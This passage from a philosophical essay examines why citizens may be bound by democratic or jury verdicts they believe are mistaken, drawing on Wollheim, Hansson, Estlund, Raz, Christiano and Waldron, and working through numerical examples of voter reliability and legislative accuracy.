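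González-Ricoy objects that this evades the paradox, because Wollheim's citizen thinks that the state ought to *enact* B, not just that people should obey B afterwards. If Dana worked in the election office and could secretly alter the count, doing so would stop the tax and do little damage to respect for the law. The good effects of obedience therefore give her little reason to hold back, but a democrat would hold back. Weiss can reply that we should judge rules, not single acts, by their effects, and that a rule allowing officials to correct elections would be disastrous. This is a good reply, but it gives Dana a reason to want the majority's choice enacted even when the majority is wrong, so she then holds both of the beliefs that made up the paradox.

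Arneson can avoid the paradox more simply, by giving up step 2 whenever the majority errs. The British political theorist Brian Barry thought that any principle that doesn't refer to other people's opinions has this implication. He wrote that if you say on such grounds that the state should do something, you are "setting yourself up as a dictator", because you are saying that you would impose the policy if you could. González-Ricoy answers that a person can favour a policy, have the power to enact it, and hold back because she thinks only democratic means are acceptable.

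González-Ricoy illustrates this with the July 2013 military coup against Egypt's elected president, Mohamed Morsi. Some who demonstrated against the coup may have disliked Morsi's policies, and one demonstrator told a newspaper that the protests were about the polls and democracy, not about Morsi. González-Ricoy infers that such people could not have been pure instrumentalists, because pure instrumentalists would have supported the coup. That doesn't follow, since someone who cares only about results may expect an army to govern worse than the president it removes. The example makes it plausible that people can oppose a government's policies and still defend its right to govern, but it doesn't show that their reasons had nothing to do with consequences.

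### Two questions about what to do

González-Ricoy's solution develops Wollheim's. He says that Dana's belief in A comes from a principle of "substantive legitimacy", by which he means roughly that A is just, and that her belief in B comes from a principle of procedural legitimacy. The first principle concerns what the state ought to do, and the second concerns what it ought to do provided that people follow the commands of a common authority. Waldron had made a similar distinction in *Law and Disagreement*. A person who says that A is the right decision is contributing to a disagreement, but when she says that the state should implement B, she is saying what to do given that people disagree.

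This explains how Dana can campaign for repeal on Saturday and pay the tax on Monday without being confused or changing her mind. It also adds to Wollheim's distinction by specifying which question each "ought" answers.

The conflict may remain, however. The philosopher Ross Harrison argued in 1970 that Wollheim's citizen faces only an ordinary moral conflict, as when someone has to lie to save a life, and that democracy therefore involves no more of a paradox than truth-telling does. González-Ricoy disagrees, because telling the truth and saving lives are both substantive principles, whereas Dana's conflict is between a substantive principle and a procedural one. But when Dana is alone with the ballot papers and has to decide whether to alter them, her two principles compete much as Harrison says. González-Ricoy can't settle the matter by placing one principle on a higher level, since he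 denies that the levels are a moral ranking. He also says that the reasons for respecting the vote can be overridden. So he has shown that Dana's beliefs are consistent as answers to two questions, but she can't work out what to do from that distinction alone.

### Hansson's four outcomes

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a more exact solution in *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox* (1993). The restatement by Hansson (1999), in *Preferences and Alternatives*, begins from the point that a preference isn't precise until we say what the alternatives are. "Tax or no tax" is too coarse a description, because Dana also cares about whether the state does what the voters decided. There are four possible combinations, and she ranks them like this:

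| Dana's ranking | What the voters choose | What the state does | Does the state respect the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No tax | No tax | Yes |
| Second | Tax | Tax | Yes |
| Third | Tax | No tax | No |
| Worst | No tax | Tax | No |

This is a single consistent ranking. To derive a simple preference for or against the tax from it, we have to compare the two policies with everything else equal, and there are two ways to do that.

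Whether Dana prefers the tax depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold fixed that the voters chose the tax, she prefers having it, her second outcome, to not having it, her third. If we instead hold fixed whether the state respects the vote, she prefers no tax either way, because the options are then her best and second outcomes if the state respects the vote, and her third and worst if it doesn't. Dana can therefore truthfully say both "everything else being equal, I prefer the tax" and "everything else being equal, I prefer no tax", because "everything else" covers different facts in each.

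Hansson shows that the same thing happens outside politics. Bill likes wearing a tie to work, but he cares more about dressing like his boss, who doesn't wear one. He can say that he prefers to wear a tie, meaning he would like a job where he and his boss both wore one, and also that he prefers not to, given the job he has.

The ranking helps show what is wrong with the other replies. A voter whose preference depends entirely on the majority is indifferent between the top two outcomes, so the conditional reply can't describe Dana. Someone who would impose the correct policy against the majority's wishes reverses the second and third. A democrat with opinions of her own prefers to win the vote, but would rather lose it than have the state ignore it. Hansson doesn't think she must rank the outcomes this way on every issue, and he gives political censorship as a case where we would expect a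 democrat to want the state to disregard the vote.

Wollheim's puzzle was about what the state ought to do, and Hansson's solution is about preferences, but the solution is easy to restate in terms of what the state ought to do. Dana thinks that the voters ought to have rejected the tax, in which case the state ought not to have introduced it. She also thinks that, given that they approved it, the state ought to introduce it, and these two views do not contradict each other.

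Dana's ranking doesn't explain why she puts the second outcome above the third. She could rank them this way whether she feared riots if the government ignored a referendum or thought that ignoring it would wrong her fellow citizens. Hansson's answer to Wollheim's paradox only had to show consistency, so this isn't a fault in it. A defender of democracy still has to argue that people should have a ranking like Dana's.

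### Obeying the result and believing it

All the replies except the conditional one let Dana keep her opinion of the tax after she loses. Rousseau would not have allowed this, because he thought that a proper vote reveals the general will. He held that a citizen in the minority should conclude that "this proves merely that I was in error".

Unlike a voter with conditional preferences, Rousseau's citizen votes on her own judgment and corrects it afterwards, so the result isn't indeterminate. But she can't believe that a properly conducted vote has produced a binding mistake. As Estlund explains, she can say that the others answered the wrong question, perhaps by voting for their private interests, in which case the vote doesn't bind her. If she has no such complaint, she has to both obey the result and believe it. Estlund finds this uncharacteristic of Rousseau, who warns in *Emile* that a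 child loses his judgment the first time he takes something on another's word without seeing its use for himself.

Rawls took the opposite view. In his doctoral dissertation he criticised appeals to exalted entities as moral authorities, arguing that we can always ask how we know the entity will behave rightly. In *A Theory of Justice* he applied the idea to voting, writing that citizens normally submit their conduct to democratic authority but "do not submit their judgment to it." Dana can pay the tax because it is the law and keep saying it is unjust.

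Rousseau's position is less attractive than Rawls's, but it is not absurd. If Dana thinks that other voters are honest and reasonably well informed, their votes are evidence. Goodin (2002) argues in *The Paradox of Persisting Opposition* that voters who update their beliefs on this evidence as probability theory requires should find even fairly small majorities compelling, so opposition ought to vanish. Suppose that 10,000 people vote independently, that each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, and that they split 5,100 to 4,900. Each of the majority's 200 extra votes multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 51/49, so together they multiply the odds by (51/49)^200, or about 3,000. A voter who was 99 per cent sure of the minority's view before the vote should now put the odds that she was wrong at about 30 to 1.

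But the calculation assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Democratic Majorities*, point out that a 60–40 result fits two possibilities. If the average voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a large majority is almost certainly correct, but if the chance is 40 per cent, the majority is almost certainly wrong. Dana can't tell from the count alone which is the case. Estlund had already argued in his 1997 essay that an outvoted citizen has no stronger grounds to believe that the voters are competent than to believe that they have made a moral mistake, so her disagreement is itself a reason to doubt their competence.

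How good a reason it is depends on how sure she was of each belief. Suppose that before the vote Dana was 90 per cent sure that the tax was unjust and, separately, 80 per cent sure that voters do better than chance on such questions. After a 60–40 vote for the tax in a large electorate, two possibilities remain:

- The tax is unjust and the voters are worse than chance: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
- The tax is just and the voters are better than chance: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

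After the vote, she should be 0.18/0.26, or about 69 per cent, sure that the tax is unjust. She is less confident than she was, but still thinks she is probably right. If she had thought the voters 95 per cent likely to be right, her confidence would have fallen to about 32 per cent, and she should have concluded that she was probably wrong. So she can reasonably go on believing that the majority is wrong only if, before the vote, she trusted her own view of the tax more than she trusted the electorate.

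There may be special reasons not to trust an electorate very far on moral questions. *The Metaethical Dilemma of Epistemic Democracy* presents one. If moral facts are independent of what people think, it is doubtful that the average voter identifies them more than half the time. If they depend on convention or on what the majority thinks, we can't expect voters to be both competent and sincere. *Rationalizing Persisting Opposition* instead holds that majorities have epistemic power over shared facts but lack epistemic authority over evaluations. On this view, a large majority might lead Dana to reconsider whether free meals help children learn, but not whether it is just to tax her for them.

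This would protect Dana's judgment, but Estlund can't accept it, because he needs democratic procedures to have some tendency to get *justice* right. If majorities are no guide at all on evaluations, that tendency would have to come entirely from their being right about the facts.

### A deck of moral statements

Estlund has another argument against Rousseau, meant to work even if the procedure is extremely reliable. An outvoted citizen denies that the law is right, so a correctness theorist who wants her to obey it can tell her only that the majority is very probably correct. Estlund thinks this reply relies on a principle he calls *probability supports moral judgment*: someone who accepts that a moral judgment is extremely probable, all things considered, has good reason to accept the judgment.

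Estlund tests the principle with a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement about which you have no strong opinion. You accept evidence that exactly 999 of the statements are true. You cut the deck and read, "Physician-assisted suicide is sometimes morally permissible." He thinks it isn't clear that you now have very good reason to accept this statement. You might consistently say that the card is almost certainly correct, but that you don't accept what it says because assisted suicide still doesn't seem permissible to you.

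Supporting a verdict while believing it wrong would be odd in science. If a physicist says that whether two events happen at the same time depends on the observer, it would normally be irresponsible to disagree just because it seems to you that it doesn't. Rawls would say that we can always use our own moral judgment to deny that a supposed moral expert is infallible. Estlund replies that this doesn't explain the difference between morality and physics, since we can also deny that physicists are infallible.

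The thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because our reluctance to accept the card may have nothing to do with morality. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, many people would hesitate to say outright that ticket 437 will lose, even knowing that its chance of losing is 99.9 per cent. Purely statistical evidence can cause this hesitation on any subject. The deck has the same structure as the lottery, with one bad card and no clue to which it is. To test whether morality makes the difference, we would have to compare this deck with one of 1,000 statements about, say, medieval history, and it isn't obvious that we would treat the two differently.

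Estlund then removes the lottery problem by making every card true. He says that even a card we know to be correct gives us no idea of what is correct about it and no moral basis for the judgment. But he concedes that "P is (certainly) true but I do not believe it" is probably not a sensible thing to think. He calls the case "somewhat puzzling" and does not pursue it further.

The most natural way out of the puzzle is to distinguish believing a moral claim from understanding why it is true. The card may give you good reason to believe that assisted suicide is sometimes permissible, even though it doesn't help you explain why to a patient's family or decide a slightly different case. Suppose the card had read, "It is wrong to eat octopus." If you trusted the deck and had no strong view about octopuses, it would be reckless to order one for dinner. It is hard to see how the card could give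 you a reason to change your order without also giving you some reason to believe the claim on it. If that is right, we can't simply withhold belief from a highly reliable source, whether a deck of cards or a very accurate AI system, even though it can leave us without moral understanding.

Estlund's fallback is that, whether or not the principle is true, not all reasonable citizens can be expected to accept it. But this argument will persuade only people who accept his acceptability requirement.

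Epistemic proceduralism doesn't depend on the deck, because it doesn't require a procedure anywhere near as reliable. Suppose Dana is 90 per cent sure the tax is unjust, and thinks the referendum had a 55 per cent chance of reaching the right answer. When the vote goes against her, her confidence should fall only to about 88 per cent. She can accept that the procedure tends to be right and still be almost as sure that it was wrong this time. In Estlund's words, the procedure gives her "moral reasons to comply, not epistemic reasons to believe." He still has to say what those moral reasons are.

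## Why a mistaken verdict can still bind

Dana can consistently think that the tax is unjust and that the state should introduce it, but this doesn't give her a reason to pay. Her reason can't be that the tax is just, since she thinks it isn't. If she has a duty to pay, the duty must come from the vote, and she would have had a similar duty if the voters had chosen a different tax.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called reasons of this kind *content-independent*. A promise is the simplest example. Promising to feed a neighbour's cat gives you a reason to feed it, and promising to water her plants gives you a reason to water them. Hart thought that commands are supposed to work the same way. A commander may order many unrelated things, and intends each order itself to be a reason for doing what was ordered.

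Some commands give people reasons to act without having authority. In Estlund's example, the bad-tempered child of a brutal dictator tells a minister to leave the palace, and the dictator will take revenge on the population if the minister stays. The minister ought to leave, but only because of what the dictator will do. Similarly, if Dana paid the tax only because she feared riots, the vote would have no authority over her. The vote has authority only if the fact that voters chose the tax is itself a moral reason to pay.

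### Practices and the acts within them

Rawls suggested in his 1955 essay "Two Concepts of Rules" that we justify a practice differently from an act within it. He imagines a son asking his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father will talk about protecting good people from bad ones. A legislator designing a system of punishment has to think about its effects, but a judge sentencing a robber doesn't have to show that this particular sentence will reduce crime.

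Rawls argued that a mistaken verdict can still bind because some rules define a practice, unlike rules of thumb, which anyone may set aside in an unusual case. A baseball batter who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole would seem to be joking. Similarly, officials who could convict innocent people whenever they thought it useful would be running a different institution, not a system of punishment with occasional exceptions. This institution, which Rawls called "telishment", would need its own justification.

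The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it *rule-worship* to keep a useful rule when breaking it would do more good. In his example, a man dying on a desert island makes his companion promise to give his gold to a jockey club. The companion is rescued and gives it to a hospital instead. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it doesn't damage the practice of promising. A jailer is in a similar position if he knows a prisoner is innocent and could secretly leave a door unlocked.

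Rawls can correctly reply that a promise wouldn't be a promise if people could break it whenever they thought that best. But this doesn't answer Smart, because the jailer already knows that the rules of his job forbid him to unlock the door. He wants to know why he should follow them tonight. A better reply is that jailers who feel sure of a prisoner's innocence are often wrong, so a policy of trusting them would be worse than a policy of obedience. But this is only a reason to be careful. To show that a mistaken verdict binds, we need to explain why it is wrong to disregard it even when we are right that it is mistaken.

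### Estlund's argument from Prejuria

Estlund imagines a country called Prejuria, where people agree that theft and assault are wrong but have no courts. A dozen people say they saw Prudence Powers, a shopkeeper, sneaking out of a rival's shop just before it burned down. Nobody will trade with her or protect her, and she is afraid to leave her house. Estlund gives three versions. In the first, things stay as they are and everyone acts on their own opinion of her. In the second, the church fathers, who meet weekly and announce what should happen to whom, decide that Powers must stay at home for nineteen years. In the third, a private group called Citizens for Public Justice starts choosing six citizens at random to hear both sides of each case and decide on punishment.

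No law or election gives these juries their power, but Estlund thinks people would have to respect their verdicts. He relies on the *antivigilante principle* that private punishment is wrong when a public system is handling judgment and punishment. Villagers may forcibly keep a known thief out of the tavern before the juries exist, but not once a jury has acquitted him, even if he is guilty.

Estlund argues that the jury's verdict can have authority over the villagers even though it doesn't order them to do anything, because some acts forbid things without a command. If you step into the road, drivers acquire a duty to slow down, but only as a side effect of your crossing. When you pin an advertisement to a noticeboard, though, much of the point is to give other people a duty not to cover it. He thinks an acquittal is like the advertisement, since preventing private punishment is much of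 the point of having a public system.

The antivigilante principle is a reason to believe that the juries have authority, but it doesn't explain why they have it. Estlund's explanation goes roughly as follows:

1. It is a humanitarian disaster for people to have no public system of justice, and everyone has a duty to do a fair share towards ending it.
2. All qualified points of view can accept that juries would do better than anarchy and better than chance. They can't all accept this about the church fathers.
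3. The juries can end the disaster only if people comply with verdicts they disagree with, and it is also valuable for people to commit themselves to complying.
4. So it would be wrong to refuse if someone asked you to consent to the juries' authority.
5. If it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, you are under that authority as if you had consented.
6. So the juries have authority over the people of Prejuria, even (within limits) when a verdict is mistaken.

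Step 1 seems to prove too much. If the need for justice creates duties for everyone, it is unclear why Prejurians should obey their own juries and not those of every other country. The American philosopher A. John Simmons calls this the *particularity problem*. Estlund replies by imagining that Oxfam opened offices all over the world, each telling local people how much to give to relieve poverty. Your duty to help the poor would then plausibly require you to do what your own office asked, rather than attend to all the offices equally. A worldwide duty can therefore require you to obey a local body if the best way to carry out the duty is to divide the world into districts.

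Step 3 mentions commitment because obeying a jury helps to end anarchy, whereas promising to obey it does not. A duty to promise, if there is one, therefore needs another source. Estlund's examples are meant to show that a promise can have value beyond making an act more likely. In one, Danielle's parents lend her money for college. They could point out that she will pay more income tax if she doesn't repay them, or they could ask her to promise to repay. Even if both would make repayment equally likely, her parents might reasonably prefer the promise. Doctors' oaths are similar, and Estlund thinks medicine is important enough that doctors have a duty to take one.

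These examples help less than they seem to, because Danielle and the doctors actually make promises. If the value lies in people having committed themselves, a country where nobody has done so lacks it. Estlund answers that the value only has to explain why people would be wrong to refuse to commit themselves if asked. That answer works only if the wrongness of a refusal nobody has made can put people under an obligation.

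### Consent that it would be wrong to refuse

Estlund begins his defence of step 5 with a point most people accept, that actual consent is sometimes void. If you lend someone your car without knowing that he has no driving licence, your consent may have no effect. Estlund suggests that a refusal of consent can be void too.

Estlund imagines a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash. She tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and he wrongly refuses to agree. If authority required consent, his refusal would free him from hers, which Estlund finds implausible. He adds that her authority survives small mistakes. If she sends Joe for bandages when it would be wiser to secure fresh water first, he should usually still fetch the bandages.

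Most citizens have never had a chance to refuse consent to their government, so they haven't wrongly refused it. Estlund thinks this doesn't matter, because if a refusal would have had no effect, they lose nothing by not being offered the choice.

The resulting duty is as strict as if the person had really promised. This helps explain why authority can require more than charity does. A duty to help others may be too weak to require military service, but people who accept a state's authority face only a small chance of having to serve. The duty to consent depends on the expected burden, and someone who later has to fight can't escape the duty to serve by pointing out that the actual burden is much higher.

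Estlund applies the full acceptability requirement only to legitimacy. For authority he mentions a "weaker counterpart", which he doesn't spell out. His discussion of the church fathers suggests what it might be. A citizen who doubts, from a qualified point of view, that they would judge more accurately than people do under anarchy isn't wrong to refuse them her consent. Her doubt protects her, but it wouldn't obviously protect a neighbour who has no such doubt. On this reading, the church fathers might have authority over some of their followers and still have no right to jail anyone. (Estlund isn't entirely consistent about this. Earlier in chapter VII he writes that authority also needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view.)

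The most serious objection to step 5, which Estlund himself raises, is that a refusal can be wrong and still be effective. His later essay *Normative Consent and Authority* adds a case in which a dog has settled in a neighbour's yard and the neighbour, just to annoy the owner, refuses to let him in. The table compares Estlund's examples.

| What someone wrongly refuses | Does the refusal still count? | What would follow if it didn't count |
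|---|---|---|
| Sex with a partner, after promising not to refuse always | Yes | The partner could touch her without her consent |
| Lending an unused car to a friend who has often lent her his | Yes | The friend could take her car |
| Letting a neighbour fetch a dog that is in no danger | Yes | The neighbour could enter her yard |
| Ever letting a roommate play music | No, after a certain point | The roommate could play music |
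| Agreeing to follow a flight attendant's orders after a crash | No | She would have a duty to obey |

In the first three cases, ignoring the refusal would let someone else interfere with her body or property. In the last case, it would only give her a duty, since authority by itself doesn't permit anyone to do anything to her. Estlund tentatively suggests that people have a stronger interest in preventing interference than in avoiding duties.

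Taxes make this suggestion difficult to accept. A duty to hand over a large part of one's income is a much greater burden than a light touch on the arm, yet a wrongful refusal is supposed to rule out the touch but not the duty. Estlund says that where the line falls is an important, unanswered question that needs more work before anyone should accept the theory. The case of Joe makes step 5 plausible in an emergency, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of ordinary taxation.

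Other critics think the appeal to consent adds nothing. Gopal Sreenivasan argued that whatever makes it wrong to refuse consent could create authority directly. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, answers that this is only the outline of an alternative until someone explains how the facts that make refusal wrong would create authority. He also points out that if Sreenivasan is right, democracy still has authority and the rest of the book's argument survives.

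In *Against Normative Consent* (2016), Frank presents a dilemma about Dana's duty to consent. If it comes from an existing duty to obey the law, her consent is superfluous. If it comes from a vaguer duty, such as helping to provide justice, she can choose another way of fulfilling it. Similarly, suppose some neighbours have agreed to lend each other one tool a month. If the agreement settles which tool I lend and when, there is nothing left for me to consent to. If it doesn't, I have to consent to lend something when a neighbour asks, but I can choose whether to lend the hedge trimmer and when.

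Estlund explains well why nobody in Prejuria can do a fair share by choosing a private alternative. If one person backed the juries, another patrolled the streets and a third gave money to victims, there would still be no common system of justice. This explanation is weaker for a modern legislature. Estlund argues that democracy resembles the juries because just laws are very valuable, everyone can take part, people think together, and no undemocratic system is acceptable as better to all qualified points of view. But a country with courts isn't in anarchy just because it lacks free school meals. Dana could accept the need for public justice and still wonder why her fair share includes obeying this law.

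In *Consent & Its Cousins*, Edmundson (2011) argues that substitutes for actual consent don't share enough of its virtues to justify political obligation. In his book, Estlund presented normative consent as having the advantage of keeping some connection with a person's will. In his later essay, he calls the distinctive part of the theory "anti-voluntarist" because, under it, some of the choices people make have no moral effect. This description seems more accurate, but it makes the theory less attractive to anyone who hoped it would reconcile authority with consent.

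### Raz: following the verdict to do better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that doesn't depend on consent. We can set it out like this:

1. People already have reasons for action that don't depend on any authority, such as reasons to avoid accidents and to support schools.
2. An authority's job is to help them act on those reasons.
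3. If a person is likely to comply better with her reasons by following an authority's directives than by acting on her own judgment, the authority is legitimate for her.
4. She gets this benefit only if she treats a directive as replacing her own judgment, and not as one more consideration to weigh.
5. So a directive from such an authority binds her even when it is mistaken.

Raz called the third step the *normal justification thesis*. Marmor explains in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* (2003) that it covers two situations. An authority may know better than its subjects what they ought to do, or it may be better placed to solve a collective action problem, such as getting everyone to drive on the same side of the road.

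Someone might follow a directive she thinks is wrong because the authority is right more often than she is. Suppose an authority answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, Dana answers 70 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 38. The authority will be right on 24 of these and Dana on 14. She will therefore do better by always following the authority than by overruling it whenever they disagree, even though she will follow it on the 14 questions where it is wrong and she is right.

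This also answers Smart's charge of rule-worship, provided that Dana can't tell which occasions those are. Raz pointed out that a mistake can be large without being obvious. If someone adds up thirty numbers, we may not notice that the total is off by thousands unless we redo the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers isn't whole and the total is, we can see immediately that the total is wrong, even if the error is tiny. Someone could refuse to follow obviously mistaken directives without having to check every directive. Raz left open whether obviously mistaken directives are binding.

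The main difficulty for Raz's test is that it may release better-informed people from authority. If Dana were right 90 per cent of the time, she and the authority would disagree on 26 questions, and she would be right on 18 of them. Raz accepted this. He thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, even if most other people were. But almost everyone knows more than the legislature about something, so the law would bind different people on different subjects. It would also often fail to bind the people with the best grounds for thinking it mistaken.

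Raz can reply that the better informed still need to coordinate with everyone else. An economist may know of a better tax system, but she can't bring it about by paying what she would owe under it. This reply works for some taxes, but its implications for trials are less clear. Suppose one of the witnesses in Prejuria really did see Powers start the fire, and the jury acquits because it doubts her eyesight. She knows better than the jury who did it, but it would still be wrong for her to punish Powers. Raz could say that she has reason to support a system that takes punishment out of private hands. If so, the verdict binds her because a public system is valuable, not because the jury is a better judge than she is. That explanation is close to Estlund's.

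The expert/boss fallacy, which is to infer authority from expertise, is also a problem for Raz's normal justification thesis, since a good doctor satisfies it but has no right to order you to take your pills. In "Just 'cause you're smarter than me...", Himma distinguishes two readings of the thesis, as a principle of practical rationality and as a principle of moral legitimacy, and notes that they aren't necessarily mutually exclusive. The doctor satisfies the thesis as a principle of rationality, but Raz needs a further reason to think that satisfying it also gives someone a right to rule.

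### Equality: nobody's judgment counts for more

Marmor thinks Raz's account leaves out fairness. In his example, George plans a skiing holiday without consulting his teenage daughter Sarah, who will enjoy and benefit from it. She can complain that he should have asked her, though not that he ignored her interests. Marmor agrees with Raz that people's main reason to follow a decision is that it is sound, and that it would normally be irrational to reject a sound decision because the procedure was unfair. He suggests that fairness may matter more when the decision is wrong.

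Thomas Christiano and Jeremy Waldron have developed this idea into an account of democratic authority. They differ in detail, but we can state their common argument as follows:

1. Citizens disagree sincerely about what their common laws should be.
2. They nevertheless need common laws.
3. An equal vote gives each person's judgment the same weight.
4. Someone who overrides a fair vote because she thinks it mistaken gives her own judgment more weight than everyone else's, and so treats them as inferiors.
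5. Treating them as inferiors is wrong even if she is right about the law.
6. So the result of a fair vote binds her even when it is mistaken.

Christiano adds that people's judgments tend to be biased towards their own interests and experiences, so each citizen has reason to worry if somebody else's judgment prevails. Waldron emphasises that majority voting doesn't require anyone to pretend to agree, and Dana's view counted for as much as anyone's when the voters decided. This is the best explanation so far of why it would be wrong for her to secretly alter the ballot papers. Even if she prevented an injustice and nobody found out, she would have decided for millions of people who had an equal claim to decide.

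Equal respect may not always require equal votes, however. Marmor bases political equality on each citizen's equal right to personal autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life. But he notes that we value autonomy most where choosing for ourselves matters more than choosing correctly, as with careers or marriages. In politics, getting the right answer often matters more. So the respect for autonomy that lets Dana choose her own career doesn't by itself show that she should have an equal vote on monetary policy.

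The argument also fits juries and courts badly. The defendant has no vote on the verdict, and neither do most of her fellow citizens. Marmor treats fairness in criminal trials as valuable because it helps produce correct results. Defenders of equality can reply that courts get their authority from a legislature that citizens elected as equals, so defying a court also defies those citizens. This reply is plausible for most existing courts in democracies, but it fails in Prejuria, where no legislature set up the juries. If the antivigilante principle applies there, verdicts can bind people even when their authority doesn't come from a democratic vote.

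Choosing the juries at random gives every citizen an equal chance to serve, which might help explain why their mistaken verdicts can bind. But the coin-flip objection to fair proceduralism applies here too, because six jurors who tossed a coin would treat people just as equally. Equality may explain much of the authority of elections, but a court also needs some ability to find out what happened.

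### Changing what the procedure aims at

Fabienne Peter argues that a theory of democratic legitimacy can value learning without using a procedure-independent standard. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (Peter 2008) holds that a democratic decision is legitimate if it results from a process that is politically and epistemically fair. The process must give people a fair chance to take part in decisions and to contribute to what the group learns.

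Peter's first main reason is that people disagree reasonably about what is good, and respecting them means letting them take part in evaluating their society's arrangements, not just giving them a good result. The second is that democratic discussion has what the economist Amartya Sen calls a constructive function, because people learn from each other what the problems are and what their own needs are. Peter thinks Estlund gives this function too small a role. If there is a correct answer for the procedure to find, continuing disagreement tends to look like a sign that somebody has made a mistake, when it may be a source of new understanding.

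For Dana, this would mean that the vote's legitimacy doesn't depend on voters tending to get justice right. That removes one of the hardest things Estlund has to prove, but it makes it less clear why the learning matters. Estlund discusses a similar view using the example of a committee planning a school dance. We might let the students decide because discussion helps them understand the reasons for and against each option, even if we don't expect better decisions. He agrees that this has some value but doubts that it is enough to justify organising a whole society's government around it. Peter's view also doesn't extend easily to trials, where the jury has to find out whether Powers burned down the shop.

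David Enoch would instead make epistemic proceduralism more like consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts or institutions by how good their results are. According to Estlund's reply, which is the source for Enoch's views here, Enoch thinks that anyone who prefers correct decisions to the best overall consequences is "fetishizing" decisions. Smart makes a similar complaint about rules. If a slightly less accurate legislature would make everyone happier and richer, Enoch doesn't see why we should prefer the more accurate one. He would also drop the acceptability requirement.

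Estlund answers that we already judge some institutions by a narrower standard. We want criminal courts to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, not to entertain the public or stimulate the economy, although those might be good too. This narrow purpose needs a justification, but it is not obviously irrational. He is willing to call his theory consequentialist if the term is broad enough to cover any moral theory. In the book, he rejects the narrower view that a government may do whatever has the best results, since it may not kill innocent people even to prevent a famine.

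Estlund finds it harder to say whether a court must itself tend to decide correctly, or whether it is enough that having such a court leads to more correct decisions in the long run. A grossly unjust court might meet only the second requirement, by causing so much anger that the country later builds a much better system. Estlund doesn't think it is obvious which version is right, and he regards both as forms of epistemic proceduralism. The first seems better at explaining why the state may enforce a mistaken verdict. The second could allow the state to jail an innocent man on the verdict of a court that hardly tried to find the truth, because later generations would have better courts as a result.

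## How accurate a procedure must be

If a mistaken verdict can bind people partly because its procedure tends to decide correctly, a defender of the procedure has to say how reliable it must be. Estlund requires democracy to do better than a random choice among the options presented, and to be acceptable to all qualified points of view as the best procedure or nearly the best.

The second part is less demanding than it sounds. Estlund grants that the ignorant may often outvote the enlightened few, and that some undemocratic arrangement may decide better than democracy does. But such an arrangement doesn't count as a rival if a qualified point of view can reject the case for it. So a democracy only slightly more accurate than a lottery could meet the standard. Under a correctness theory, democracy would have to be much more accurate for most laws to be legitimate.

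Estlund reasons the same way about trials. Most people would doubt the authority of a court that was only moderately reliable, and he suggests this is because they assume a better court is possible. He thinks people would still have to comply with such a court's verdicts if no one could devise a better one.

### Two measures of accuracy

A medical test may be accurate in that it rarely misses a disease, or in that it rarely reports one that isn't there. Estlund calls the first property *sensitivity* and the second *discrimination*. He adds that we have to judge the whole system of testing, including how often it runs the test. A monitor that never checks for a virus gives no false alarms. Similarly, a legislature that never passes anything passes no unjust laws, but it also fails to pass the laws that justice requires.

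Justice requires some laws, forbids others, and leaves the rest optional. Nobody wants a legislature to pass every law that justice permits, and it does little harm if some of the laws it passes are optional. Estlund therefore concentrates on two measures:

- *Requirement sensitivity* is the probability that the procedure enacts a law, given that justice requires it, or P(enacted | required).
- *Permission discrimination* is the probability that justice permits a law, given that the procedure enacts it, or P(permitted | enacted).

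A random procedure selects laws without regard to justice, so it enacts required laws at the same rate as any others, and the laws it enacts are as likely to be permissible as proposals in general. In symbols, P(enacted | required) = P(enacted), and P(permitted | enacted) = P(permitted). Estlund counts a procedure as better than random if it beats at least one of these benchmarks and falls below neither. If it beats one and falls below the other, he says there is no simple answer to whether it is better than random.

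Suppose a legislature considers 1,000 proposals and enacts 500 of them. The table compares its record with what we would expect if it chose 500 proposals at random.

| | All proposals | Legislature enacts | Random draw enacts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice permits | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| Justice requires (also counted as permitted) | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Justice forbids | 400 | 100 | 200 |

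Of the 500 laws the legislature enacts, 400 are just, so its permission discrimination is 80 per cent, against a base rate of 60 per cent. Its requirement sensitivity is also 80 per cent, because it enacts 80 of the 100 laws that justice requires, although it enacts only 50 per cent of proposals overall. It clearly beats chance, but it has passed 100 unjust laws and failed to pass 20 that justice requires. Epistemic proceduralism can still treat those 100 unjust laws as legitimate, within limits.

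Estlund is wrong to say that permission discrimination is equivalent to the procedure's being very unlikely to enact a law that justice forbids. In the example, 20 per cent of the enacted laws are unjust, but the legislature enacts 25 per cent of the forbidden proposals. The difference can be much larger. If justice forbade only 10 of the 1,000 proposals and the legislature passed all 10 among its 500, then 98 per cent of its laws would be permissible even though it had stopped none of the unjust proposals. That result is worse than chance, because 99 per cent of the proposals were permissible to begin with. The two formulations always give the same result on whether a procedure beats chance, which is what the standard requires.

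These figures also give a parking rule and a famine relief bill equal weight. Estlund wants a score that gives more weight to important decisions, and to keep this manageable he proposes looking at six *primary bads*: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He chose disasters that are worth avoiding from every qualified point of view. Some Christians would think the damnation of souls worse than any of these, but not everyone could accept avoiding damnation as a test of government. He thinks it would be absurd to defend democracy by showing that it avoids famine slightly more often than a lottery would. He conjectures that a proper democracy would do far better than chance on the primary bads, and that its weighted score would therefore beat chance even if it handled lesser matters badly. Establishing this would take a lot of evidence about particular institutions,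 and he doesn't try to do so in the book.

### Obeying only the verdicts one agrees with

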